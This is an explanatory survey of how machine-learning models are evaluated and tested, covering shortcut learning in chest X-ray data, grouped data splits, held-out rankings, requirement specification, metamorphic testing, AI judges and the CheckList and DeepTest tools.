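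*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shortcut can produce a nearly perfect cross-validation score without any medical evidence. The team used a public collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia, with an official split into 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images. Their classifier, a combination of many small decision trees, received only properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes, colour mode and JPEG compression settings, and not the X-ray itself.

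In five-fold cross-validation on the training pool, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Balanced accuracy averages the share of pneumonia cases and the share of normal cases that a model gets right, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers trained the classifier on the pool and ran it on the official test images, it scored 0.496.

The files for sick and healthy children in the training pool must have gone through different storage or processing. Each fold contained the same difference, so using it improved the classifier's cross-validation score. Researchers who merge the official sets and split them again at random risk including that difference in both new sets. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies that pooled the images and reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. Their own best-ranking network reached 0.858 on the official test images. The studies used different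 models and training, so the gap in accuracy does not measure the effect of the shortcut.

Duplicates could have caused a similar pattern, so Vangala and colleagues removed exact copies. They then shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale and measured how closely each test image correlated with the training images. No test image reached their threshold of 0.98. At a looser threshold of 0.95, they flagged 14 of the 624 test images for inspection. A cruder method that compares short digital fingerprints flagged about 93% of the test set, because most chest X-rays have the same general layout.

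They also checked whether the official training and test images were interchangeable. They trained a classifier to guess which set an image came from, using features from an existing ResNet-50. Its AUC would be near 0.5 if the sets were alike, but it was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for normal X-rays. When they shuffled the set labels as a control, the AUC fell to 0.503. In another control, they made their own training and validation sets, keeping related images of a patient in the same set, and the classifier reached only 0.542. The official test images therefore differ from the training pool, though the cause can't be determined from the released records.

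None of this proves that a neural network trained on the X-rays uses the file difference. The eight pretrained networks in the study had AUCs between 0.893 and 0.974 on the official test images, where the file classifier was no better than guessing, so they had learned something more useful. But their errors were uneven between the two classes. The best-ranking network caught 99.6% of pneumonia cases but recognised only 62.6% of normal X-rays, the class in which the two sets differed most. A poorly placed decision threshold explains part of this. Choosing the threshold with the test labels, which is useful for diagnosis but not a fair test, raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.083 across the networks.

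Networks can learn shortcuts from images. *SpurBreast* (2025) compares breast MRI datasets in which irrelevant features either are or aren't linked to the label. When the link was strong, validation accuracy reached nearly 100% within a few passes through the data, but test accuracy stayed near 50%. Test accuracy stayed close to validation accuracy when there was no link.

Models that handle both text and images can have a similar problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) finds that reward models, which score other models' answers, can learn to judge an answer from its text while neglecting the picture. These shortcuts worked on test data that resembled the training data but failed on other data. A training method designed to discourage them raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six settings where the test data differed from the training data.

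### Splitting by device, person and time

A grouped split keeps all examples from one device, person or place in the same subset, and a time-ordered split trains on older records and tests on newer ones. Both prevent some leakage and can expose a model that relies on features specific to one group or period.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much the choice of data split matters. Their networks locate a person in an underground mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings, which vary slightly from place to place because rock and ore distort the Earth's field. The team collected data in a former silver mine and a former uranium mine. In the silver mine, the network chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a stretch of gallery with a walking direction. The team trained 112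 configurations of the network under each of three splits.

The score was macro precision, which is how often the network is correct when it predicts a given location, averaged over locations. Its median was 0.992 on random splits, 0.797 on splits that held out a phone, and 0.532 on splits that held out both a person and that person's phone. Chance would give about 0.01.

Overlap between examples explains part of the high random-split score. Each example is a window of up to 700 consecutive readings. If a new window starts at every reading, neighbouring 700-reading windows share 699 readings, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows in the training set. Starting a window every 100 readings instead of every two lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256 in matched configurations, although it also left less training data.

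The random split was just as poor at ranking the configurations. The rank correlation between random-split scores and scores on a new phone was 0.33, and for a new person it was 0.30. Without the 16 configurations that received only the total strength of the magnetic field, which failed under every split, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on a new phone or person. The rankings for a new phone and a new person agreed closely with each other.

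One cause was the choice of inputs. In the uranium mine, adding the phone's tilt and heading to the three components of the magnetic field raised the median score by 0.010 on random splits, but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. How a phone tilts depends partly on who is carrying it, so the extra readings may have helped the network recognise a particular walk instead of the place.

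A grouped split can still only rearrange data already collected. The silver-mine data came from three phones and two people, so the score for a new person measures transfer from one person to one other, no matter how many windows it includes. A driving dataset with no snow has no snowy group to hold out. The data can also be grouped by the wrong variable. In the pneumonia data, keeping each patient's images together would probably not remove the file shortcut, because the files differ by diagnosis, not by patient.

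Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone that had not existed when they collected the training data. They could reach only 42 of the 95 classes. On those classes, with the best set of inputs, the median score of networks previously tested on a new person fell from 0.656 to 0.422. Some of the fall may come from the labels, because the original markers had gone and the team had to reconstruct their positions. Grouped splits had originally given a more realistic estimate of performance than random splits, but in matched configurations, networks trained under a grouped split had no clear advantage at the later date.

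Time-ordered splits have a similar limit. The satellite-image benchmark FMoW-WILDS trains models on images from 2002 to 2013 and tests them on images from 2016 to 2018. The test covers whatever changed between those periods, but a new kind of satellite or building in 2026 could still cause failures that it missed.

### When held-out rankings carry over

Held-out scores have nevertheless often ranked models correctly on new data. In the best-known test of this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order barely changed. A straight line described the results well:

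new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

On the new images, the leading model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and it moved from first to third place. The much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and kept its position. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the original test images had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. The original scores were therefore useful for choosing a model, but they predicted its accuracy on the new images poorly.

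In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line fit the results with an R² of 0.996 for the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for the satellite images from later years, where 1 is a perfect fit. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

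They offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose two classes have centres at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction, and a linear classifier separates them with weights θ. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the conditions change, so that the centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

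Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line. This no longer holds if the change happens along a direction that some classifiers rely on much more than others, as when a shortcut disappears. Real images are far more complicated, so the formula shows how the pattern can arise but doesn't guarantee it for a particular dataset.

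In tumour detection, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data very poorly. Miller and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The correlation was also weak when they added ordinary random noise to small photographs (R² = 0.44), but much stronger when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs (R² = 0.93).

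Models with better held-out scores sometimes perform worse on data from different conditions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on several real datasets, and warn that researchers who choose models by held-out score in such cases will miss the ones that perform best under the new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one possible cause. When some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which can reduce its accuracy more after the conditions change.

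These results are consistent with the random-seed experiments. The ImageNet replication compared models whose original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, and differences that large usually persisted in the replication. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose held-out scores were within a few tenths of a point of each other, so those scores gave almost no basis for ranking them.

Testers can sometimes check whether a familiar ranking of models is likely to hold on new data before they have labels for it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares the line for accuracy with a similar line for how often pairs of models give the same answer. Testers can calculate agreement without labels, for example on images from a new hospital or city. Agreement is only indirect evidence, because two models that share a shortcut can give the same wrong answer.

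The held-out ranking is a sensible default for choosing between models of clearly different accuracy, if they will be used on data collected in much the same way as the test data. Developers who are choosing between near-equals, or moving a model to a new hospital or camera, need tests of the behaviour they care about. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing these tests around the requirements of each application instead of relying on a few standard benchmarks. They also found that results on different tests were often weakly correlated, so a model that performs well on blurred images may still fail on pixelated ones.

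## Writing requirements and deciding whether an output fails

Two testers who apply a requirement to the same output should reach the same verdict. Ordinary prose is often too vague for that, so requirements engineers have developed fixed sentence patterns. Mozumder and colleagues use this one:

If *precondition*, then the model shall *postcondition*.

In this form, the driving rule is: if another vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, then the model shall not accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 such requirements for models that drive, classify photographs, read handwritten digits or detect eyeglasses in portraits. Here are five of the others:

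| Model | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A red or yellow light controls the car's lane | Decelerate |
| Driving | The car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | Do not steer right |
| Driving | A vehicle is in the lane to the left and within 7 metres | Do not steer left |
| Photographs | A single real animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | Label it as some kind of bird |
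| Photographs | A single animal has no limbs and no ears | Label it as some kind of snake |

Testers build these conditions from glossary terms, phrases with an agreed meaning such as "in front" or "in the same lane". Each term is true or false of an input, and testers combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Some terms are shorthand for others. For example, "within 10 metres" means within 4 metres, between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10. In the glossary for portraits, "black hair" also means not brown, not blond and not bald.

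The driving rule applies only when all three terms are true of the same vehicle. Suppose one car is 8 metres ahead in the next lane and another is 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The rule does not apply, even though one vehicle is within 10 metres and another is in the same lane. Mozumder and colleagues therefore attach the terms to individual vehicles instead of to the whole image.

A separate glossary defines the terms used in postconditions, because a model's outputs are numbers or labels. "Accelerate" means the acceleration output is above zero. "Not steer to the right" means the steering output is zero or more, since negative values steer right.

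### Requirements that leave most of the task undefined

Each of these requirements is meant to be a necessary condition, which every correct model meets but some incorrect models also meet. For example, the bird requirement accepts any of 59 labels, so a model that labels a hen a pelican passes.

The driving rule is a substitute for a law that specifies no distance. The Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-816. Following too closely* forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the road conditions. In a decision published by Virginia Courts, the judges treated this as a right to follow as closely as is reasonable in the circumstances. Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles recommends the gap of two to four seconds but tells drivers to increase it when conditions change. A program cannot check whether a gap is "reasonable",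 so testers need a rule that it can check.

A substitute is safe to use if every violation of it is also a violation of the original. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of the substitute, and let P* and Q* be those of the original. A model N violates the substitute on an input x when P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false. This guarantees a violation of the original if

- P implies P*, so that the substitute applies only where the original applies; and
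- Q* implies Q, so that the substitute allows every output that the original allows.

Then P*(x) is true and Q*(N(x)) is false. Testers can therefore narrow a precondition or loosen a postcondition without creating false alarms, although the tests will miss more errors. Widening the precondition or tightening the postcondition catches more errors but can report acceptable outputs as failures.

A "shall" requirement also needs a numerical threshold, because no learned model is right every time. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, suggest requirements such as detecting stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. They would also let developers specify a required confidence level, such as 99.9% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%. If no test fails, this takes ln(0.001) / ln(0.95) tests, which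 rounds up to 135.

### Writing the operational domain as attributes and values

A requirement applies only within the operational domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. Jöckel and colleagues use the example of a model that recognises traffic signs on German roads. They recommend that testers consider factors that affect the quality of the image, such as rain or a dirty lens, and combine them. A list for this model might look like this:

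| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway, rural, urban |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow, fog |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Camera lens | Clean, dirty |
| Sign surface | Clear, partly covered by snow |

This list has 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Each value can also serve as a glossary term, so testers can write a requirement for signs partly covered by snow at dusk. The list does not show how often each combination occurs.

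Jöckel and colleagues write that developers often skip this step and collect a representative sample instead. Important conditions, such as snow-covered signs in their example, can then be missing from the test data without anyone noticing. But listing the conditions takes expert knowledge, and experts will fail to foresee many situations that occur on roads. Test results also give no certainty about conditions outside the domain, and a model in use may have no reliable way to detect that it has left the domain.

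### Tracing tests to requirements in aviation and cars

Aviation regulators already expect software developers to connect each test to a requirement. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes it as a set of objectives, activities for satisfying them, and evidence that they have been satisfied. Applicants following the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) must satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains in its *DO-178C Guidance* that developers must trace test cases to requirements and all source code to low-level requirements. They must also trace the low-level requirements through higher-level ones to the requirements for the whole system.

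Developers can still connect each test of a learned model to a requirement, but they cannot connect the model's weights to requirements in the same way. No particular weight in the driving network implements the rule about the vehicle ahead. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint committee's presentation of its planned standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this problem. The draft standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It also excludes software above level C, the middle of five levels, which leaves out the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

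This standard is not yet in force. At the time of the presentation, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

In December 2024, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard. According to ISO's summary, it covers how to derive safety requirements, how to verify and validate the system, and what evidence is needed to argue that the whole system is safe. A developer making that argument has to show which requirement each piece of evidence supports, so a single accuracy figure is not enough.

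### Known labels and limits on the output

The simplest oracle compares the model's output with a known correct label. Supplying that label can be difficult even for experts. *DeepXplore*, a 2017 project on testing neural networks, notes that a security professional will have trouble judging whether a program is malicious without running it. Jöckel and colleagues add that establishing whether a cancer therapy succeeded takes a complex study. This oracle misses every error on unlabelled inputs. It raises a false alarm when the label is wrong, or when a picture has two reasonable labels and the tester recorded only one.

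A tester needs less knowledge to apply a constraint on the output. For the bird requirement, the tester needs to know that the animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, but not its species. The constraint misses any error within the permitted set, which matters more when the set is large. A classifier that output random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 would pass the bird test 5.9% of the time. A driving model that set the sign of its acceleration at random would pass the driving rule half the time, and one that never accelerated would always pass.

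False alarms usually come from inputs that do not satisfy the precondition, but the limit can also cause them. For example, an acceleration output of 0.001 breaks the rule, although no passenger would feel it. Testers can allow a small tolerance, but they will then miss equally small violations that matter.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some requirements concern how one output relates to another. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, introduce them with a bank's credit model. If the model refuses an applicant, it should still refuse that applicant with a lower income. A test could go as follows:

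1. The tester gives the model the record of an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, and the model refuses the loan.
2. The tester copies the record and changes only the income, to 25,000.
3. The model approves the loan for the altered record, which violates the requirement.

If the model refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 but approves the same applicant at 25,000, with nothing else changed, at least one of the decisions is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know whether the bank should approve or refuse at either income. If f(x) is the model's decision on record x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the requirement is f(x′) ≤ f(x), where x′ is the same record with a lower income.

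Such a check needs two runs because neither output contains information about the other. A k-safety property is a requirement that takes k runs to check. The rule connecting the two loan decisions is a 2-safety property, whereas "a person with no income should be denied a loan" is a 1-safety property. The first rule is also a metamorphic relation, which states how outputs should relate when a tester changes an input in a known way.

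A test needs more runs when chance affects the outcome. Christakis and colleagues tested a model that lands a simulated spacecraft whose engines behave partly at random. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time to land, so it should land at least as often as before. The researchers ran ten landings on the original ground and ten on the lower ground, using the same random seeds for both. Because checking this requirement takes 20 runs, it is a 20-safety property.

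Their tool, Nomos, lets testers write the precondition, the code that runs the model and the postcondition in a short file, then generates and runs the tests. They wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets and ran 5,000 tests per property, repeating everything with ten random seeds. Nomos found violations of 26 of the properties. The income rule was only an illustration, and the credit properties they tested concerned the loan amount, credit history, years of employment, job and instalment rate.

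Passing was not always a good sign. Four of the six properties without violations held because the tested feature almost never affected the model's decisions. A credit model that ignored income would pass the income test every time. A metamorphic relation also misses any mistake that a model makes consistently, so a model that refused every applicant would pass too.

The number of violations depends heavily on how testers choose the inputs. Two of the properties express the same rule, that a person's predicted risk of reoffending should not fall when their number of misdemeanours increases or rise when it decreases. A neural network violated this rule in about 620 distinct tests that raised the number, but in only 4 that lowered it. In the published example for felonies, the tool adds between 1 and 10 to the person's number. If it did the same for misdemeanours, many altered records would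 have been unlike any in the training data, which could explain the difference.

Changing one feature can also alter the meaning of the others. The credit records include each applicant's instalments as a percentage of disposable income. Suppose a tester raises the loan amount but leaves this percentage and the repayment period alone. The instalments are now larger, so the altered record describes someone with a higher income, and it may be reasonable for a model to approve the larger loan. Christakis and colleagues count such an approval as a violation. They found about 122 violations of this kind in their decision tree, some of which may be false alarms.

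Metamorphic relations can also prevent false alarms, as Enişer (2025) shows in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* for models that control vehicles and robots. An oracle that reports every crash as a failure is sometimes wrong, because the surrounding traffic can make a crash unavoidable. Testers have no perfect driver to show whether a crash could have been avoided, but they can look for cases where the model succeeds in one situation and fails in an easier version of it. The success is evidence that the failure was avoidable.

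Enişer also applied the method to models that translate code between programming languages, using 38 properties. One property is that renaming a parameter in the original function should not change the number of parameters in the translated function.

### Disagreement between models

*DeepXplore* introduced another way to test deep networks without labels, by comparing several networks that do the same job. If one gives a different answer from the rest, at least one of them is probably wrong. The researchers tested 15 networks, three on each of five datasets that included photographs, driving scenes and malware.

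The tool does not wait for disagreements to occur. It starts with an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j, and changes the input to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ · F_j(x)[c],

where the sum is over the other networks, F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Increasing this quantity lowers network j's confidence in c and keeps the others confident. A further term rewards activating units inside the network that earlier tests did not activate. For images, the researchers allowed only changes such as different lighting or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens.

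On average, the tool found an input that exposed a disagreement within a second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left when given the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when given a slightly darker version.

*DeepXplore* is a white-box tool because its search uses the networks' weights. Its oracle only compares outputs, so black-box testers can use it too if they have a second model for the task.

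This oracle cannot detect an error that all the models share. Suppose two networks each misread 5% of images and disagree on 4%, and one of them is right every time they disagree. They must then make the same mistake on 3% of images, so the comparison misses 60% of each network's errors. Networks trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes, especially if they have learned the same shortcut.

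A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. If two networks have learned a shortcut and the third has not, a majority vote marks the only correct one as wrong. When a task has several acceptable answers, the models may all be right. For example, one car may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both safely.

### People and AI models as judges

When no rule defines a good output, a person can judge it, but this takes time and clear instructions. For *MANGO*, a study of models that control robots, Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 2,814 runs to evaluate and considered it too much work to watch them all. They watched videos of 336 failed runs to identify the step at which each went wrong. Human judges miss whatever they cannot see, such as a malicious instruction inside a program. They can also raise false alarms when they know more than the model did, for instance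 because they have seen the rest of the video.

Another AI model can do the judging instead. It needs a question it can answer from the material, and testers need some human verdicts to check its answers against. Mozumder and colleagues used such a model to judge inputs, asking it a yes-or-no question for each image and glossary term, such as whether the animal had feathers. On portraits, they found its answers quite accurate compared with human labels. AI judges are especially useful for free text, such as when checking whether a chatbot's reply follows its developer's published rules.

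An AI judge tends to miss errors it would make itself, and it can raise false alarms by misreading the requirement or reacting to something irrelevant, such as an answer's style. Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 10,000 outputs, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also rejects 2% of correct outputs. It reports 90 real failures and 198 false ones, so about 69% of its reports are wrong. Testers who publish a failure rate based on an AI judge should therefore have people check a sample of both the outputs it failed and those it passed.

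### Oracles that AI models write for robots

Valle and colleagues used AI models to write the oracles themselves. The robots they studied receive camera images and an instruction such as "store the bottle of water in the fridge". The usual oracle, written by hand for each task, checks only where the objects are at the end. MANGO generates a more detailed one in three stages:

1. It breaks a set of instructions into reusable actions, such as opening, picking up and placing.
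2. For each action, it writes a check that uses functions of the simulator, such as whether an object is inside a container.
3. For each new instruction, it arranges the actions in order and attaches their checks. For the bottle, opening the fridge and picking up the bottle can happen in either order, but both must come before placing the bottle inside, and closing the fridge comes last.

At each stage, one model writes a draft, others look for mistakes, and another accepts the draft or sends it back. In the third stage, ordinary program code also checks that the oracle can run. On two robot benchmarks, about 80% and 93% of the finished oracles ran. When Valle and colleagues removed the code check and kept the AI reviewers, those shares fell to 47% and 4%. The AI reviewers had approved many oracles that didn't work, and the code check caught many of them.

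The generated oracles that ran gave the same verdict as the hand-written ones in 91% of the 2,814 runs. Valle and colleagues examined all 263 disagreements. At least 93 came from mistakes in the generated oracles, such as a check for a closed door that named the wrong object. In other cases, the generated oracle was stricter for a good reason. In one run, a robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, then accidentally pushed it in while closing the door. The generated oracle failed this run, while the hand-written one passed it because the bottle ended up in the right place.

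On one task, the generated oracles passed 48 runs that the hand-written oracle failed. Objects had sometimes bounced out of a container after the robot put them in. The generated oracles accepted an object that had been inside at some point, whereas the hand-written one required it to be inside at the end. Valle and colleagues blame the bouncing on unrealistic physics in the simulator and consider the task complete. That is debatable, because someone who asks a robot to put an object in a container presumably wants it to stay there.

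Human inspection also exposed faults in the simulator functions that the oracles used. One function decided whether a robot had lifted an object by measuring its height above the ground, so it counted objects resting on a table as lifted. At first, the generated oracles matched a human judge on which step had failed in 50% of cases. After the researchers corrected this function and another that measured distance from the robot's hand, agreement rose to 78%.

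### Can anyone specify a task that needs deep learning?

Developers use deep learning mainly for tasks they cannot write down as rules. If someone could state exactly which arrays of pixels show a bird, a conventional program could recognize birds. A critic might conclude that specification-based testing works only where deep learning is unnecessary. Mozumder and colleagues partly agree, saying that machine learning researchers generally assume nobody can define the target function precisely.

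However, testers can recognise some wrong answers without being able to define the right one. Nobody has a formula for good driving, but accelerating at 50 km/h towards a car a few metres ahead is an error on any reasonable definition. Similarly, a model that rejects a loan applicant but approves the same applicant after their income falls has made a mistake, even if nobody can prove whether the applicant deserves the loan. A single valid counterexample shows that the model violates the requirement, even if much of the task remains undefined.

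The reply is weaker for preconditions, because although it is easy to check whether a label belongs to a set of birds, a person or program still has to recognise the feathers and the beak. Testers avoid this problem when they control the input, as with the loan records, where they change one number and know what they changed. For images, they need people, another model or a simulator to establish what the picture shows, and any of these can be wrong.

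The critic is also right that people write requirements only for what they can put into words. A driving model could satisfy every requirement in the table and still hesitate at junctions or make its passengers sick. Passing the tests rules out the errors the requirements describe, up to the limits of the sample. Other kinds of evaluation have to cover the rest of the model's behaviour.

### When the requirement is wrong

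A mistaken requirement can make a good model look bad. The snake requirement's precondition is too broad because it covers any single animal without limbs or ears. A slug has neither, and "slug" is an ImageNet label, so a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a slug would fail. Adding "scales" to the precondition would exclude slugs, but a tester would still have to decide whether a fish's fins count as limbs.

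The steering requirement for the rightmost lane has the opposite fault, a postcondition that is too strict. A car has to steer right to stay in its lane on a right-hand bend, so every model that follows the bend fails the requirement as written. The requirement is presumably meant to keep the car on the road, and a postcondition about the car's position in the lane would express that better.

Requirements that look reasonable separately can also conflict. Suppose the car is in the rightmost lane, away from any intersection, with another vehicle 5 metres away in the lane to its left. One requirement in the table forbids steering right and another forbids steering left, so only an output of exactly zero satisfies both. A network that produces a continuous steering value will almost never output exactly zero, so it will fail one of the two however well it drives. A tolerance around zero would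 remove the conflict on a straight road, but not on a bend.

Correcting a requirement can show that the test inputs lack necessary information. The 10-metre rule is too strict in slow traffic, and the obvious fix is to add a minimum speed to its precondition. But a single camera image does not show the car's speed, so a tester who has only the image cannot tell whether the corrected rule applies, and a model that receives only the image lacks the information to apply it. The tester would need to add speed to the model's inputs or test the model on sequences of images.

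Testers can find many of these mistakes before testing a model by applying the requirements to recordings of competent driving. If careful drivers steer right in thousands of scenes where a requirement forbids it, the requirement needs correcting. Testers cannot check the income rule this way with past loan records, because each record contains only one decision at one income.

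## Building tests from templates and input transformations

Testers can produce inputs for a requirement about text by filling the gaps in a sentence pattern. For images, they can alter pictures they already have. Both methods produce thousands of tests with little effort, usually with a known expected result.

### CheckList's table of tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for black-box testing of language models. Testers fill in a table whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The examples below are for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral.

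| Test type | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a short input with a known label | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral |
| Invariance: a change that should not matter | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same sentiment |
| Directional: a change with a known effect | Add "You are lame." to the tweet | Sentiment no more positive |

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so testers can run them on tweets that nobody has labelled.

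Minimum functionality tests often come from templates. One template for negation is

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Suppose the negations are "didn't" and "can't say I", the verbs are "love" and "like", and the things are "food", "flight" and "service". The tool generates every combination of one negation, one verb and one thing, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all with the expected label "negative". With 5 negations, 20 verbs and 50 things, it would generate 5,000 sentences, and a sixth negation would add 1,000 more.

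A mistake in a list multiplies in the same way. To help testers fill the lists, CheckList uses a language model to suggest words that fit a gap. For "I really … the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and testers have to sort them. If "regret" ended up among the 20 positive verbs, 250 of the 5,000 sentences would have the wrong label. The test would then wrongly report a failure when a model correctly classified "I didn't regret the flight" as positive.

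### What CheckList found in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on film reviews. The table lists some of the failure rates, in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
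| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These figures are dated, but they show what held-out data can miss. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed most of the tests with a negation at the end. A real review usually contains other clues to its sentiment, which a template can leave out.

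Customers may rarely write sentences like those a template generates, so a model's failure rate on them does not estimate how often customers will see errors. Some failures also reflect a mismatch between the test and the model's training. BERT failed 94.6% of tests on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data contained only positive and negative labels.

Templates are especially useful for changing one detail at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model the sentence "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked it who was a doctor. They repeated the test with other names in the same pattern. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time.

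### Whether CheckList helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. In the table, which shows averages per person, a bug is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

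| | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, less than the variation between participants. Someone who had not written any of the tests rated the bugs again, and the overall results were nearly identical.

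The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service tried CheckList in a session of about five hours. They had already tested the service extensively, including on negation, but still found many bugs they hadn't known about. Their ideas for tests included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implicit negation such as "I wish it was good". The session had no comparison group, so part of the benefit may have come from spending five hours on testing with the researchers' help.

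Luz de Araujo and Roth later noticed that one set of question pairs in the published tests had the wrong label (*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, 2023). The tests marked pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a model that correctly distinguished them would fail.

They also found that some directional tests are almost impossible to fail. One such test weakens a statement with a phrase like "a little" and requires that the model's confidence not rise. The model they tested had an average confidence of 0.97, which left little room for a rise. Confidence is also a poor measure of how strong a sentiment is, because a model can be completely certain that a text is mildly positive.

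### The same image operations in training and testing

Testers can alter images with simple operations. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used nine of them on driving scenes:

- To change the brightness, they added a constant to every pixel value. To change the contrast, they multiplied every value by a constant.
- They shifted, rotated, enlarged or slanted the picture by moving each pixel to a new position. A rotation by angle θ followed by a shift of (a, b) moves the pixel at (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b).
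- Blurring replaced each pixel with a combination of its neighbours. For fog and rain, they combined several Photoshop filters.

Developers use many of the same operations in training, where the practice is called data augmentation. Each training step applies a random transformation t to an image x with label y, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on t(x), still using y as the correct label. This exposes the model to more variation than the collected images contain.

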